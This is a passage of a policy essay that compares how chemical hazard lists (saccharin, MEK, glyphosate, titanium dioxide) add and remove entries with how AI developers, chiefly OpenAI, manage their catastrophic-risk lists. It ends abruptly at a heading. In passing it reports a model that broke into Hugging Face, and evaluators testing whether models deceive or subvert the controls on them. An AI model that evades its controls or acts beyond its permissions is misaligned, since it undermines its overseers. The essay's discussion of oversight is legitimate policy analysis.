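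NTP's decision had no automatic effect on EPA's hazardous-waste lists, and EPA took another ten years to follow. EPA had listed saccharin in 1980 solely as a suspected carcinogen, so a laboratory that threw away a jar of pure saccharin was disposing of hazardous waste, although people could sweeten their coffee with it. According to EPA's proposal, the Calorie Control Council did not petition for removal until April 2003, nearly three years after NTP's decision. EPA removed the entries in December 2010, more than seven years after the petition.

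### Ethyl acrylate and the role of dose

The 2000 edition of the Report also dropped ethyl acrylate, a chemical used to make latex paints and textiles. It had caused tumours in the forestomach, a part of the rodent stomach that people lack, when researchers delivered high concentrations directly into the animals' stomachs. These doses badly irritated the tissue and made its cells multiply. NTP removed the entry because the tumours appeared only under these conditions and because people are unlikely to swallow large amounts of ethyl acrylate over a long period.

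The second reason is about exposure, which the Report has always considered to some extent, even though it is a list of hazards. In 1978 Congress told the health department to list carcinogens to which a significant number of US residents are exposed, and NTP lets reviewers consider dose and route of exposure. IARC leaves such questions to others and still lists ethyl acrylate in Group 2B.

NTP's two reasons also differ in how long they will last. If the tumours arise only in badly irritated tissue, that will remain true however people use the chemical, but a new product could change how much of it people swallow. Similarly, an AI capability that appears only when someone spends a great deal on computing power will take less money to produce as computing gets cheaper. Developers who remove an entry because of that expense should check the price again before long.

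### The Report's record of removals

The Report includes a table of delisted substances and the reasons for removing them. They fall into three groups:

| Reason | Substances |
|---|---|
| No significant exposure in the United States | Aramite, a pesticide; chlornaphazine, a former cancer drug; cycasin, a toxin from cycad plants |
| Evidence insufficient under the criteria | Methyl iodide; 5-nitro-o-anisidine; p-nitrosodiphenylamine |
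| Evidence reassessed in the light of mechanism or dose | Saccharin; ethyl acrylate |

A substance can be removed from a list and still be dangerous. Chlornaphazine caused bladder cancer in patients, and IARC has it in Group 1, but it is absent from the American list because Americans don't take it. If a company brought the drug back, the entry should return immediately, without any new research. Methyl iodide should return only if someone finds better evidence that it causes cancer.

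Removals are rare compared with additions. The 2000 edition dropped two substances and added or upgraded fourteen, leaving 218 listings. By 2021 there were 256.

### Two statutory tests

Congress wrote tests for removal into the laws that established the air-pollutant list and the Toxics Release Inventory. Both laws make it harder to remove a chemical than to add one, but they require different kinds of proof.

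A substance belongs on the air-pollutant list if it presents, or "may present", a threat to health or the environment. EPA can remove it only if there are adequate data to conclude that its emissions cannot reasonably be expected to cause harm. The burden of proof has historically been on the petitioner, who must resolve any critical uncertainty caused by missing information (EPA 2005). The agency does not demand absolute certainty. It can accept uncertainty about a substance's exact toxicity if exposure is very low, or uncertainty about exposure if there is evidence that only very high levels cause harm.

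EPA can add a chemical to the Toxics Release Inventory if it meets any one of three criteria. The first is significant short-term harm to health, at concentrations that routine releases are likely to cause beyond the site boundary. The second is cancer, birth defects or another serious chronic effect, and the third is serious environmental harm caused by the chemical's toxicity. EPA's *Methyl Ethyl Ketone; Toxic Chemical Release Reporting* (1998) points out that the agency may remove a chemical only if there is not sufficient evidence for any of the three.

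| | Air-pollutant list | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to list | The substance may present a threat | Sufficient evidence of one of three kinds of harm |
| Needed to remove | Adequate data to conclude that no harm is reasonably anticipated | Insufficient evidence of all three |
| Likely fate of a poorly studied chemical | Stays on | Can come off |
| Time allowed to answer a petition | 18 months | 180 days |

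The third row matters most for AI because many candidate capabilities are poorly studied. A poorly studied entry stays on the list under the air-pollutant test but can be removed for that reason under the inventory's test.

The strictness of the test for removal should depend partly on how carefully the entries were chosen. Suppose that 90 of 100 entries are dangerous, and that a review misjudges one in ten of the dangerous entries and one in ten of the harmless ones. It would remove 9 dangerous entries and 9 harmless ones, so half the removals would be mistakes. If only 50 of the 100 were dangerous, the same review would remove 5 dangerous entries and 45 harmless ones, and one removal in ten would be a mistake. A list with good evidence for each entry should therefore be hard to shorten. There is less reason to protect entries added in bulk, such as the 309 chemicals and 20 chemical categories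 in the first version of the inventory, which Congress created by combining two existing state lists.

### Methyl ethyl ketone

Methyl ethyl ketone (MEK) is a solvent used in paints, glues and printing inks. Congress put it on both lists. In November 1996, a panel of the chemical manufacturers' trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, petitioned EPA to remove it from both.

#### The toxic-release list

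EPA refused the first request in March 1998, after sixteen months. Its review had found that MEK was not very toxic and did harm only at high doses. But MEK also helps to form ozone in the lower atmosphere, which damages people's lungs and stunts plants, and industrial sites released nearly 80 million pounds of MEK into the air in 1994. EPA argued that this indirect effect was enough to keep MEK on the list, because it makes no difference to the victim whether a factory released the toxic substance itself or a chemical that later helped to form it.

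A federal appeals court disagreed. In *Amer Chemistry Cncl v. Leavitt, Michael O., et al* (2005), the D.C. Circuit held that a chemical on the inventory must at least cause harm through exposure to the chemical itself. EPA had proposed to define toxicity as the potential to harm living systems, and its lawyer conceded that this would allow the agency to list water. The court also noted that Congress intended the inventory to inform communities about nearby releases so that they could take precautions, but ozone can do its damage hundreds of miles from the source. EPA removed MEK in June 2005, as the court required.

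Nobody in the case disputed that MEK contributes to ozone or that ozone is toxic. The court decided only that this kind of indirect harm was outside the scope of the list. AI list-makers could have the same argument about self-improvement, which OpenAI lists even though faster research does not hurt anyone by itself. If a list covered only direct harm, that entry would have to be removed. List-makers should therefore say in advance whether indirect harm counts.

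#### The air-pollutant list

For the second petition, EPA had to compare the amount of MEK that people might breathe with a safe level. It started from a study of birth defects in mice, which it converted to an equivalent human exposure of 1,517 milligrams per cubic metre of air. It then divided by 3 for differences between mice and people, by 10 for differences among people, and by another 10 for missing studies:

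1,517 / (3 × 10 × 10) ≈ 5 milligrams per cubic metre

At the worst plant in the petition, a computer model predicted an annual average of 1.2 milligrams just outside the site, about a quarter of the safe level. EPA thought real exposures would be even lower because nobody lived at that spot.

The result depended heavily on how EPA calculated the safe level. The previous level, from 1992, was 1 milligram per cubic metre, which the worst plant would have exceeded. Opponents complained that the new figure came from the same mouse study as the old one. EPA replied that its methods for converting animal doses had improved and that outside scientists had reviewed them. An entry can therefore fail a test it once passed even if nobody has done a new experiment.

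EPA described the data as inadequate for judging whether MEK could cause cancer in people, and nobody had run a standard two-year animal study of it. But most tests for genetic damage were negative, and MEK's structure resembles that of acetone, which raises little concern about cancer. During the review, EPA learned that a related solvent might be weakly carcinogenic in rodents. It attributed this to a branch in the other solvent's structure that MEK lacks, and three outside reviewers agreed. One opponent argued that missing data do not show that a chemical is non-toxic, and another that EPA should resolve any uncertainty in favour of protection. EPA answered that the law requires adequate data but does not require EPA to remove all doubt.

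Opponents also asked what would happen if emissions rose after the delisting. One pointed to a plant that emitted 500 tons a year but had a permit for 2,200. EPA refused to consider hypothetical increases, because if it did, it could never remove anything. It had some room for error, since the worst plant could have quadrupled its emissions before reaching the safe level, and emissions from the hundred largest sources had fallen by about 20% between 1994 and 2003. EPA also said it could put MEK back on the list if emissions rose significantly.

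That promise was weaker than it sounded because the court-ordered removal of MEK from the inventory had just ended EPA's main source of data on MEK emissions. The agency planned to estimate emissions from how much MEK industry used. An AI developer creates the same problem for itself if it stops testing for a capability when removing it from the list. It should keep running at least a cheap test and say which result would put the capability back on the list.

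EPA removed methyl ethyl ketone (MEK) from the air-pollutant list in December 2005, nine years after the petition. The 18-month limit for deciding on a petition starts only when the petition is complete. EPA announced in June 1999 that this one was complete, but still missed the deadline by years. MEK remained subject to hazardous-waste rules. When a commenter asked EPA to change those rules too, the agency replied that the petition concerned only the air-pollutant list.

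### Caprolactam and the missing verdict of safety

Caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, came off the air-pollutant list in 1996. It was the only agent that IARC ever placed in Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". In its evaluation, reproduced in the chemical safety database IPCS INCHEM, IARC found no studies of cancer in people, but it did find evidence suggesting a lack of carcinogenicity in animals.

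Now that Group 4 is gone, an agent with caprolactam's record would go into Group 3 with hundreds of poorly studied agents. Smith and Perfetti (2019) estimate that about a quarter of Group 3, or some 125 agents, would fit better in Group 4 (*An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately*).

Saccharin's move to Group 3 did not mean that IARC had found it safe, although its makers could reasonably present the move as good news. IARC says a Group 3 classification is "not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety". This caution is justified because even the best human studies cover only certain cancers, populations, doses and periods, and they can never exclude a very small risk.

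But list-makers can acknowledge those limits and still record a favourable result. An AI developer could keep a public register of capabilities it has investigated and found not to warrant listing, with the date, models tested and test conditions. Without a register, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has seriously investigated an unlisted capability, and people have to restart the argument with each new alarm.

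### What keeps an entry on the list

Chemical entries generally stay until someone successfully argues for removing them. NTP explains that each edition of the Report on Carcinogens carries over the substances from earlier ones. None of the six chemical schemes gives each entry an expiry date. The Clean Air Act calls for periodic revisions of its list, but its 18-month deadline applies only to petitions.

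Removals therefore tend to happen when a company has enough at stake to assemble the data, as sweetener makers did for saccharin and solvent makers did for MEK. A harmless chemical with little commercial value may stay on a list indefinitely because preparing a petition would cost more than complying with the rules. This is a small injustice if few people use the chemical, but it makes a list's age and length poor guides to how much of it is still justified.

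California checks some of its entries without waiting for a petition. The Proposition 65 list includes chemicals that another government body requires to be labeled or identified as causing cancer or reproductive harm. *Reconsideration of Chemicals Listed via the Formally Required Mechanism* (2019), a flow chart from the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), shows how the office monitors whether those requirements still apply. If a requirement seems to have lapsed, the office announces that it intends to delist the chemical and takes comments for 30 days. It also considers whether the chemical should be on the list for another reason. This works because the office knows why each chemical is there. Courts can also remove entries, as EU judges did with the classification of titanium dioxide.

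AI developers' own lists have almost the opposite default. A developer can drop an entry by publishing a new version of its framework, without a petition or any set standard of proof. California's 2025 law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but it doesn't make them justify each entry again. A review date for every entry would be more useful for AI than for chemicals, because the evidence goes out of date much faster. If the developer misses the date, the entry should stay. Otherwise the developer could remove a capability by neglecting to review it.

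### Four grounds for removal

People can mean four things when they say that an entry no longer belongs on a list. Each requires different evidence and implies a different reason for putting the entry back.

| Ground | Example | What the list-maker must show | What should restore the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard was disproved | Saccharin | The original evidence does not indicate harm to people | New evidence of harm |
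| Exposure has ended | Chlornaphazine | People no longer encounter the hazard | A return to use |
| The list's scope changed | MEK on the toxic-release list | The harm is outside the list's purpose | A wider scope |
| Another body took over | Ozone from MEK | Someone else has the duty and the means to control the harm | That body's failure to act |

"Disproved" is a strong word even for saccharin, since NTP found the case against it inadequate but could not rule out every danger. Disproving an AI threat model would mean showing that one of its steps cannot work, however good the AI's help is. If today's models fail a test, that is much weaker evidence.

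Exposure to an AI capability rarely ends completely. Companies can't recall published weights, and safeguards only reduce exposure.

When a developer removes an entry because the list's scope has changed, the danger may be as great as before. The developer should say so plainly, because readers will otherwise assume that it has learned something reassuring. A single removal can also have several grounds. OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear capabilities to its watch list partly on grounds of exposure, which the scarcity of fissile material limits, and partly on grounds of scope, because secrecy limits what the list can usefully cover. If fissile material became easier to get, only the second reason would still hold, and OpenAI would have to decide whether it was enough.

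The fourth ground is the easiest to claim without much evidence. When EPA took MEK off the hazardous air pollutant list, it declined to consider ozone because the Clean Air Act already covered ozone under a separate programme. That programme had its own legal powers and staff, and it did not depend on MEK being listed. A developer that drops persuasion, or any other capability, because another team will handle it should be able to say which team, what that team will measure and whether it can stop a release.

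## Who nominates, who decides and who can object

A developer that gives a poor reason for removing an entry faces few consequences unless someone outside the company can challenge it. Chemical lists give outsiders several chances to object, starting with the choice of what to review.

### How a candidate reaches review

IARC can't review every suspected carcinogen, so about every five years it convenes an advisory group to set priorities. Scientists, government agencies and members of the public can nominate agents. The latest group, 28 scientists from 22 countries, met in March 2024 and considered more than 200 candidates. The group based each agent's priority on whether people currently encounter it and whether there was enough evidence to support a new or changed classification (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024, *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the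 IARC Monographs*).

The group rejected alefacept, a discontinued psoriasis drug, because it found no evidence of exposure. It also rejected microplastics, which people encounter everywhere, because it thought the evidence on cancer was still too thin for a classification. Exposure counts only at this stage, not in the classification that follows. AI list-makers could likewise use numbers of users to decide which capabilities to investigate first.

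Whoever sets the agenda can also delay an entry for years without rejecting it. By 2024, IARC had not evaluated a pesticide since 2015. That year its advisory group gave high priority to 19 pesticide recommendations, including atrazine, alachlor and vinclozolin, which IARC reviewed in 2025.

The US Report on Carcinogens is more open. Anyone can nominate a substance for listing, reclassification or removal. The National Toxicology Program (NTP) invites comments on the nominations it is considering and presents its plan for each review to its board of scientific counselors at a public meeting. It then publishes a draft assessment with a preliminary recommendation. Companies and campaigners can comment on the draft before outside experts review it in public. NTP then revises the draft, and the health secretary makes the final decision.

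IARC keeps its drafts private, saying they would give a misleading impression of a consensus that the experts are still working out. Publishing a draft lets a company point out a mistake before it does damage, but also gives companies with large budgets another chance to apply pressure.

Opponents of an American listing can also go to Congress. After the 2011 edition listed styrene and upgraded formaldehyde, Congress ordered the National Academy of Sciences, which had not made the original decisions, to review both. The entries stayed on the list during the review, and the academy's experts supported both decisions in 2014.

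### Conflicts of interest

NTP's board split 4 to 3 over saccharin in 1997, so a single member with a hidden interest could have changed its advice. IARC tries to prevent this by making experts declare their interests before it invites them to a meeting. They must report investments, jobs, research funding, consulting (including paid work as an expert witness) and any public positions they have taken on the subject. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so outsiders can report anything missing.

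Experts with a disqualifying conflict can still attend as *Invited Specialists* if IARC needs their knowledge. They may join the discussion and help describe how people are exposed to the agent, but they may not write about the cancer data or take part in the classification. Observers, who often come from industry, may not lobby the experts at any time. IARC's own staff take part in the classification only to explain the rules.

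These precautions work better against financial interests than against attachment to a theory. IARC wants experts who have published on the subject, so some will have to assess their own studies or those of a rival. Someone unconnected with a study must therefore write or check its summary and lead the discussion. A stricter rule might leave a panel with nobody who understood the data.

If a panel assessed the dangers of OpenAI's models under IARC's standards, OpenAI's employees could take part only as Invited Specialists. They could explain how a model works and what the tests found, but not decide whether a capability belonged on the list.

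### How glyphosate got two verdicts

In 2015, IARC and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reached opposite conclusions about whether the weedkiller glyphosate is a carcinogenic hazard. Both had competent experts but followed different rules.

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Studies admitted | Publicly available studies | Public studies plus unpublished ones from companies |
| Substance assessed | Glyphosate and the commercial weedkillers that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
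| Question | Can it cause cancer under any circumstances? | Does the active ingredient meet the EU's criteria for classification and approval? |
| Human evidence | Limited | Very limited |
| Animal evidence | Sufficient | Does not show that it causes cancer |

The choice of studies made a large difference. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has served as an expert witness in lawsuits over glyphosate, compared the tests for genetic damage that IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency had used. IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70% of which found damage, while EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which found none. Part of the gap may come from the substance tested, because commercial weedkillers contain other ingredients, some of which may be more toxic than glyphosate. Journals also tend to favor positive results, and companies have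 an interest in negative ones.

The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. Suppose four groups of 50 mice get no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and 0, 0, 1 and 3 mice develop a rare tumour. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the untreated and high-dose groups about 12% of the time, which isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. But if the doses are evenly spaced, chance would produce such a strong upward trend across all four groups only about 2% of the time. IARC gave weight to trends like this, while EFSA gave more weight to comparisons between pairs of groups and discounted tumours that appeared only at very high doses or at rates common in untreated mice.

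Because IARC accepts only public evidence, a working group may have to ignore relevant data. In 2015 a study of more than 50,000 American pesticide applicators had unpublished data that showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most concerned IARC. The chair of IARC's working group knew about the data because he had worked on the study, but the group could not use them. The question remained open after the researchers published their results in 2018. A year later, another team pooled those results with five older studies and found a 41% higher risk of the disease among the most heavily exposed people.

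EFSA's rule had a different drawback, which was that outsiders could not check the company studies. In 2019 an EU court overturned EFSA's refusal to release some of the glyphosate studies, and since 2021 the law has required EFSA to publish the studies companies submit, apart from confidential details. IARC also gives companies a chance to make unpublished studies public in time for a review. AI developers have most of the evidence about their own models, so a similar rule would suit them. A company could use its internal tests to argue for removing an entry only if it published enough detail for others to check them.

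### Ghostwriting and the dispute in 2026

Court cases against Monsanto, the company that developed glyphosate, led to the release of internal documents in 2017. These indicated that Monsanto employees had helped write an influential 2000 review, which found glyphosate safe, without being listed as authors. The journal retracted the review in late 2025. According to Nestle (2026), who reproduces part of the retraction notice, the journal's reasons included possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto and uncertainty about which parts Monsanto employees had written.

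A researcher who had asked for the retraction said in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that a 2013 review had still not been retracted. According to the newspaper *Le Monde*, Monsanto ghostwrote that review too. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction. Several of them work for consultancies or chemical companies.

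The retracted paper reviewed other people's experiments, so its retraction does not change the quality of those experiments or show that glyphosate causes cancer. The retraction matters more to agencies that relied on the review's judgement than to IARC, whose current rules let it exclude reviews that report no original data. EPA told The New Lede, in *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), that its next glyphosate assessment would not rely on the paper. The agency expected to publish a draft of that assessment for comment in 2026.

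None of the main verdicts has changed. Glyphosate is in IARC's Group 2A, and the 2024 advisory group saw no evidence to justify reclassifying it. The EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023. On June 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of lawsuits by people who said Monsanto should have warned them about cancer. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* reports that the majority pointed to EPA's approval of a label with no such warning. Johnson (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* that the central issue was who decides what a pesticide label says. The ruling settled which body's opinion counts for the label but did not resolve the scientific disagreement.

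### Titanium dioxide in court

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and sunscreen. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's expert committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and the European Commission adopted that classification for certain powders, effective October 2021. Manufacturers and users of the pigment had already sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification.

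The case depended on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing very fine titanium dioxide particles. If a rat inhales so much dust that its lungs can no longer clear it, tumours may result from the overload and be weak evidence of a risk to people. The committee therefore had to estimate how much of the lungs' clearing capacity the dust had filled. This depends on the dust's volume, which is its mass divided by its density. The committee used 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre, the density of a single solid particle. But such fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so the same mass of dust takes up more space.

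At the density the committee used, 100 milligrams of dust would take up about 23 cubic millimetres. If half of each clump were empty space, the same dust would take up about 47 cubic millimetres, and the overload would be twice as large. The judges found that the committee had overlooked the clumps' lower density, and so had not considered everything relevant to the study's reliability.

The law also required the danger to be an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide. The General Court held that it was not, because it came from particles of a certain size and quantity. France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 an advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, recommended upholding their appeals, but the court dismissed them that August. It based its decision on the committee's failure to consider all the relevant factors and did not rule on whether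 the danger was an intrinsic property.

The judges did not find titanium dioxide safe. IARC still lists it as possibly carcinogenic, and its 2024 advisory group gave one very fine form of it medium priority for review. The Commission could try again with a better calculation. The case shows that judges can catch a serious mistake without being toxicologists, as long as the experts publish their reasoning. The companies could challenge the density figure because the committee had disclosed it. Nobody could challenge OpenAI's decision on nuclear capabilities in the same way, because OpenAI never said which of its criteria those capabilities failed.

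However, the classification stayed in force during the appeal, so companies had to comply for almost four years with a rule that the courts eventually struck down.

### Who controls the frontier lists

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework, including its list, and on individual models. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without consulting the group. The board of directors can reverse Leadership's decisions.

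| List | Who can propose an entry | Who decides | How outsiders can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Anyone | Experts without disqualifying conflicts | Submit studies before the meeting; nominate the agent for another review |
| Report on Carcinogens | Anyone | The health secretary, advised by NTP | Comment on drafts; petition for removal |
| EU classification | Mainly national authorities and companies | The European Commission, after an expert committee's opinion | Comment on proposals; sue, if directly affected |
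| OpenAI's main list | No public procedure | The chief executive or a designee | No formal route |

The company therefore writes the list that it must obey. OpenAI says it uses feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government where appropriate, and employees can report suspected violations of the framework. But OpenAI doesn't have to publish a draft or answer objections before it removes an entry. When it announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, it said it intended to involve external organisations but didn't say whether they would have a vote.

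It is also unclear who inside OpenAI looks for candidates that are not yet on the list. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Those are the three entries already on the main list, and a new candidate is easy to neglect unless someone has the job of looking for it.

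### What outsiders can change

Companies have less freedom under the EU's Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and campaign groups. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, organised the work. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess all four named risks and cannot drop one by editing its own framework. It still decides which other risks to add and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, can show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

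The AI Office sees the signatories' frameworks and model reports, and it can demand information and test models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could use these powers against a company that ignored a serious risk outside the Code's four named risks. Adding a fifth for everyone would mean revising the Code, which the Office can encourage and organise. An independent scientific panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model, but an alert does not change the list. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts, so judges may have to examine a developer's reasons for leaving a risk out.

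Outside assessors have better access to models but no authority over the categories. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four organisations whose staff would work with the company's internal systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

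Transluce's work is the most relevant to deciding what to list. If it found that OpenAI could measure manipulation well, OpenAI would find it harder to justify leaving the risk off its main list because nobody can measure it. But Transluce could not itself add manipulation to the list, and a test of whether a model manipulates people unprompted may reveal little about how persuasive it can be when a user asks.

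The assessors can publish their findings, within limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

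Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

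An outsider with access to internal information from several companies might notice a danger that all of them have left off their lists. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR intends the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose, so they kept some control over what the public learned.

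### The case for company discretion

Companies can act much faster than public bodies. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it had reached that conclusion only the night before. IARC announces the agents it will review about a year before a meeting and publishes the full results about nine months afterwards. An AI list updated at that pace would describe models that developers had already replaced.

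Developers also know things that outsiders don't, because they can test a model during training and some of what they learn is too dangerous to publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Another argument for discretion is that companies might add fewer entries, especially for speculative dangers that could turn out to be harmless, if they needed an outsider's permission to remove any.

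The argument from speed is strong for rating a model but weaker for choosing what goes on the list. OpenAI could respond to Astra overnight without changing its list, because cybersecurity had been on it since 2023. If a new danger appears suddenly, a company should be free to add it the same day. Removing an entry is rarely urgent. Waiting a few months costs the company money and may delay useful products, but it seldom puts anyone in danger.

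Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement. OpenAI had better access than anyone to the model that broke into Hugging Face, and still underestimated it. Apollo concludes from the same incident that outsiders need access during development. The importance of access is therefore at least as good a reason for giving it to outsiders as for leaving the decision to the company.

A company could therefore keep the power to add entries immediately but have an independent party review removals before they take effect. To avoid discouraging speculative additions, it could put them on the watch list, where removal would be easier. The reviewer would need access to confidential tests, a deadline measured in weeks, and no financial stake in the result. The embedded assessors have some of that access, but OpenAI chose them and negotiated their terms. A public body would be more independent. OpenAI's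 *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* already calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and an institution that could do this would have much of the expertise needed to judge removals.

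## How persuasion left one list and joined others

Persuasion is the only capability that OpenAI has taken off its main list without putting it on the watch list. OpenAI explained the decision in a single paragraph, and outsiders had no formal chance to object.

### Levels and ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In choosing them, OpenAI tried to find the smallest set of tripwires that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

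The entry covered both fixed content, such as articles, and conversations. OpenAI's main concern was cost. Strong persuasion is rare and usually takes a lot of human work, whereas a model can produce anything up to its own level of ability for almost nothing. Suppose a campaign pays canvassers $20 an hour to hold ten-minute conversations with voters. A million conversations would cost about $3.3 million in wages, and a model that was as good as the canvassers could hold them for far less. OpenAI therefore defined the lower three levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could match:

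| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a random person | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
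| Critical | Superhuman | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

A model reached Critical if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" contrary to that person's "natural interest". OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated High or below.

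No model whose rating OpenAI published in 2024 or early 2025 was rated above Medium. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. GPT-4o's text had only just crossed the Medium threshold, and its voice had not. Because the highest category determined the overall rating, persuasion alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model. OpenAI (2024) also rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion that December. The same rating appears in the company's *o3-mini system card* from January 2025 and in two cards from that February, the *GPT-4.5 system card* and the card for *deep research*, an agent that browses the web and writes long reports.

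We can't infer much from five Medium ratings about whether the models were improving, because the level covered everything from the persuasiveness of a typical op-ed to just below that of someone who can change a whole country.

OpenAI's tests were also a poor match for the High level. In one test of o1, people rated the persuasiveness of replies to opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model's reply beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time, and OpenAI would have called more than 95% clearly superhuman. But this percentage measures how often the model wins, not by how much. If every model reply were very slightly better than every human one, the model would score 100% and still be nothing like a country-wide change agent. In two other tests, o1 tried to trick another AI model, rather than a person, into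 donating money or saying a code word.

By February 2025 OpenAI was itself reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It wrote in the card for deep research that the real risk also depends on how someone personalises the content, distributes it and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had caught often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which ratings of single replies can't capture. It added that deep research was too slow and used too much computing power to suit a mass campaign. This last point was about exposure and applied only to deep research. OpenAI noted that a propagandist would probably prefer a cheaper, faster model.

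These were good reasons to design better tests. Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed the entry.

### The removal

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it was focusing on frontier AI risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion."

It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples of its own contribution were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops a standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

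OpenAI's remaining reason was that it already dealt with persuasion elsewhere. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also mentions restrictions on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

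OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Its sentence about severe harm has a footnote to the severity floor, which suggests that persuasion failed on severity. But the 2023 framework already used the same figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, along with severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". If persuasion was no longer severe enough, OpenAI's assessment of persuasion must have changed more than its threshold did. OpenAI did not explain why a capability that could be used to control nation-states no longer qualified.

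Persuasion may instead have failed on measurability, given the doubts in February, or on the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since people can often correct a false belief or vote out a government. The reason matters to anyone who wants persuasion back on the list, because a better test would answer an objection about measurement but wouldn't show that the harm is severe or that it can't be undone.

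None of this explains why OpenAI left persuasion off the watch list, which requires only the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI added nuclear capabilities to that list in the same update, although it could not fully study them outside a classified setting. It already had several tests for persuasion and had published persuasion ratings for at least five models. It seems much more likely that OpenAI preferred to deal with persuasion elsewhere than that it believed even superhuman persuasion could not contribute to severe harm.

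Parts of the old entry survived. In 2023, OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. In the 2025 watch list, social engineering appears under long-range autonomy, and deception appears under Undermining Safeguards, a category for models that work against the controls on them. These categories would cover a model that tricks an employee during a cyberattack, but not a political operative who uses a model to mislead voters.

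### The objections

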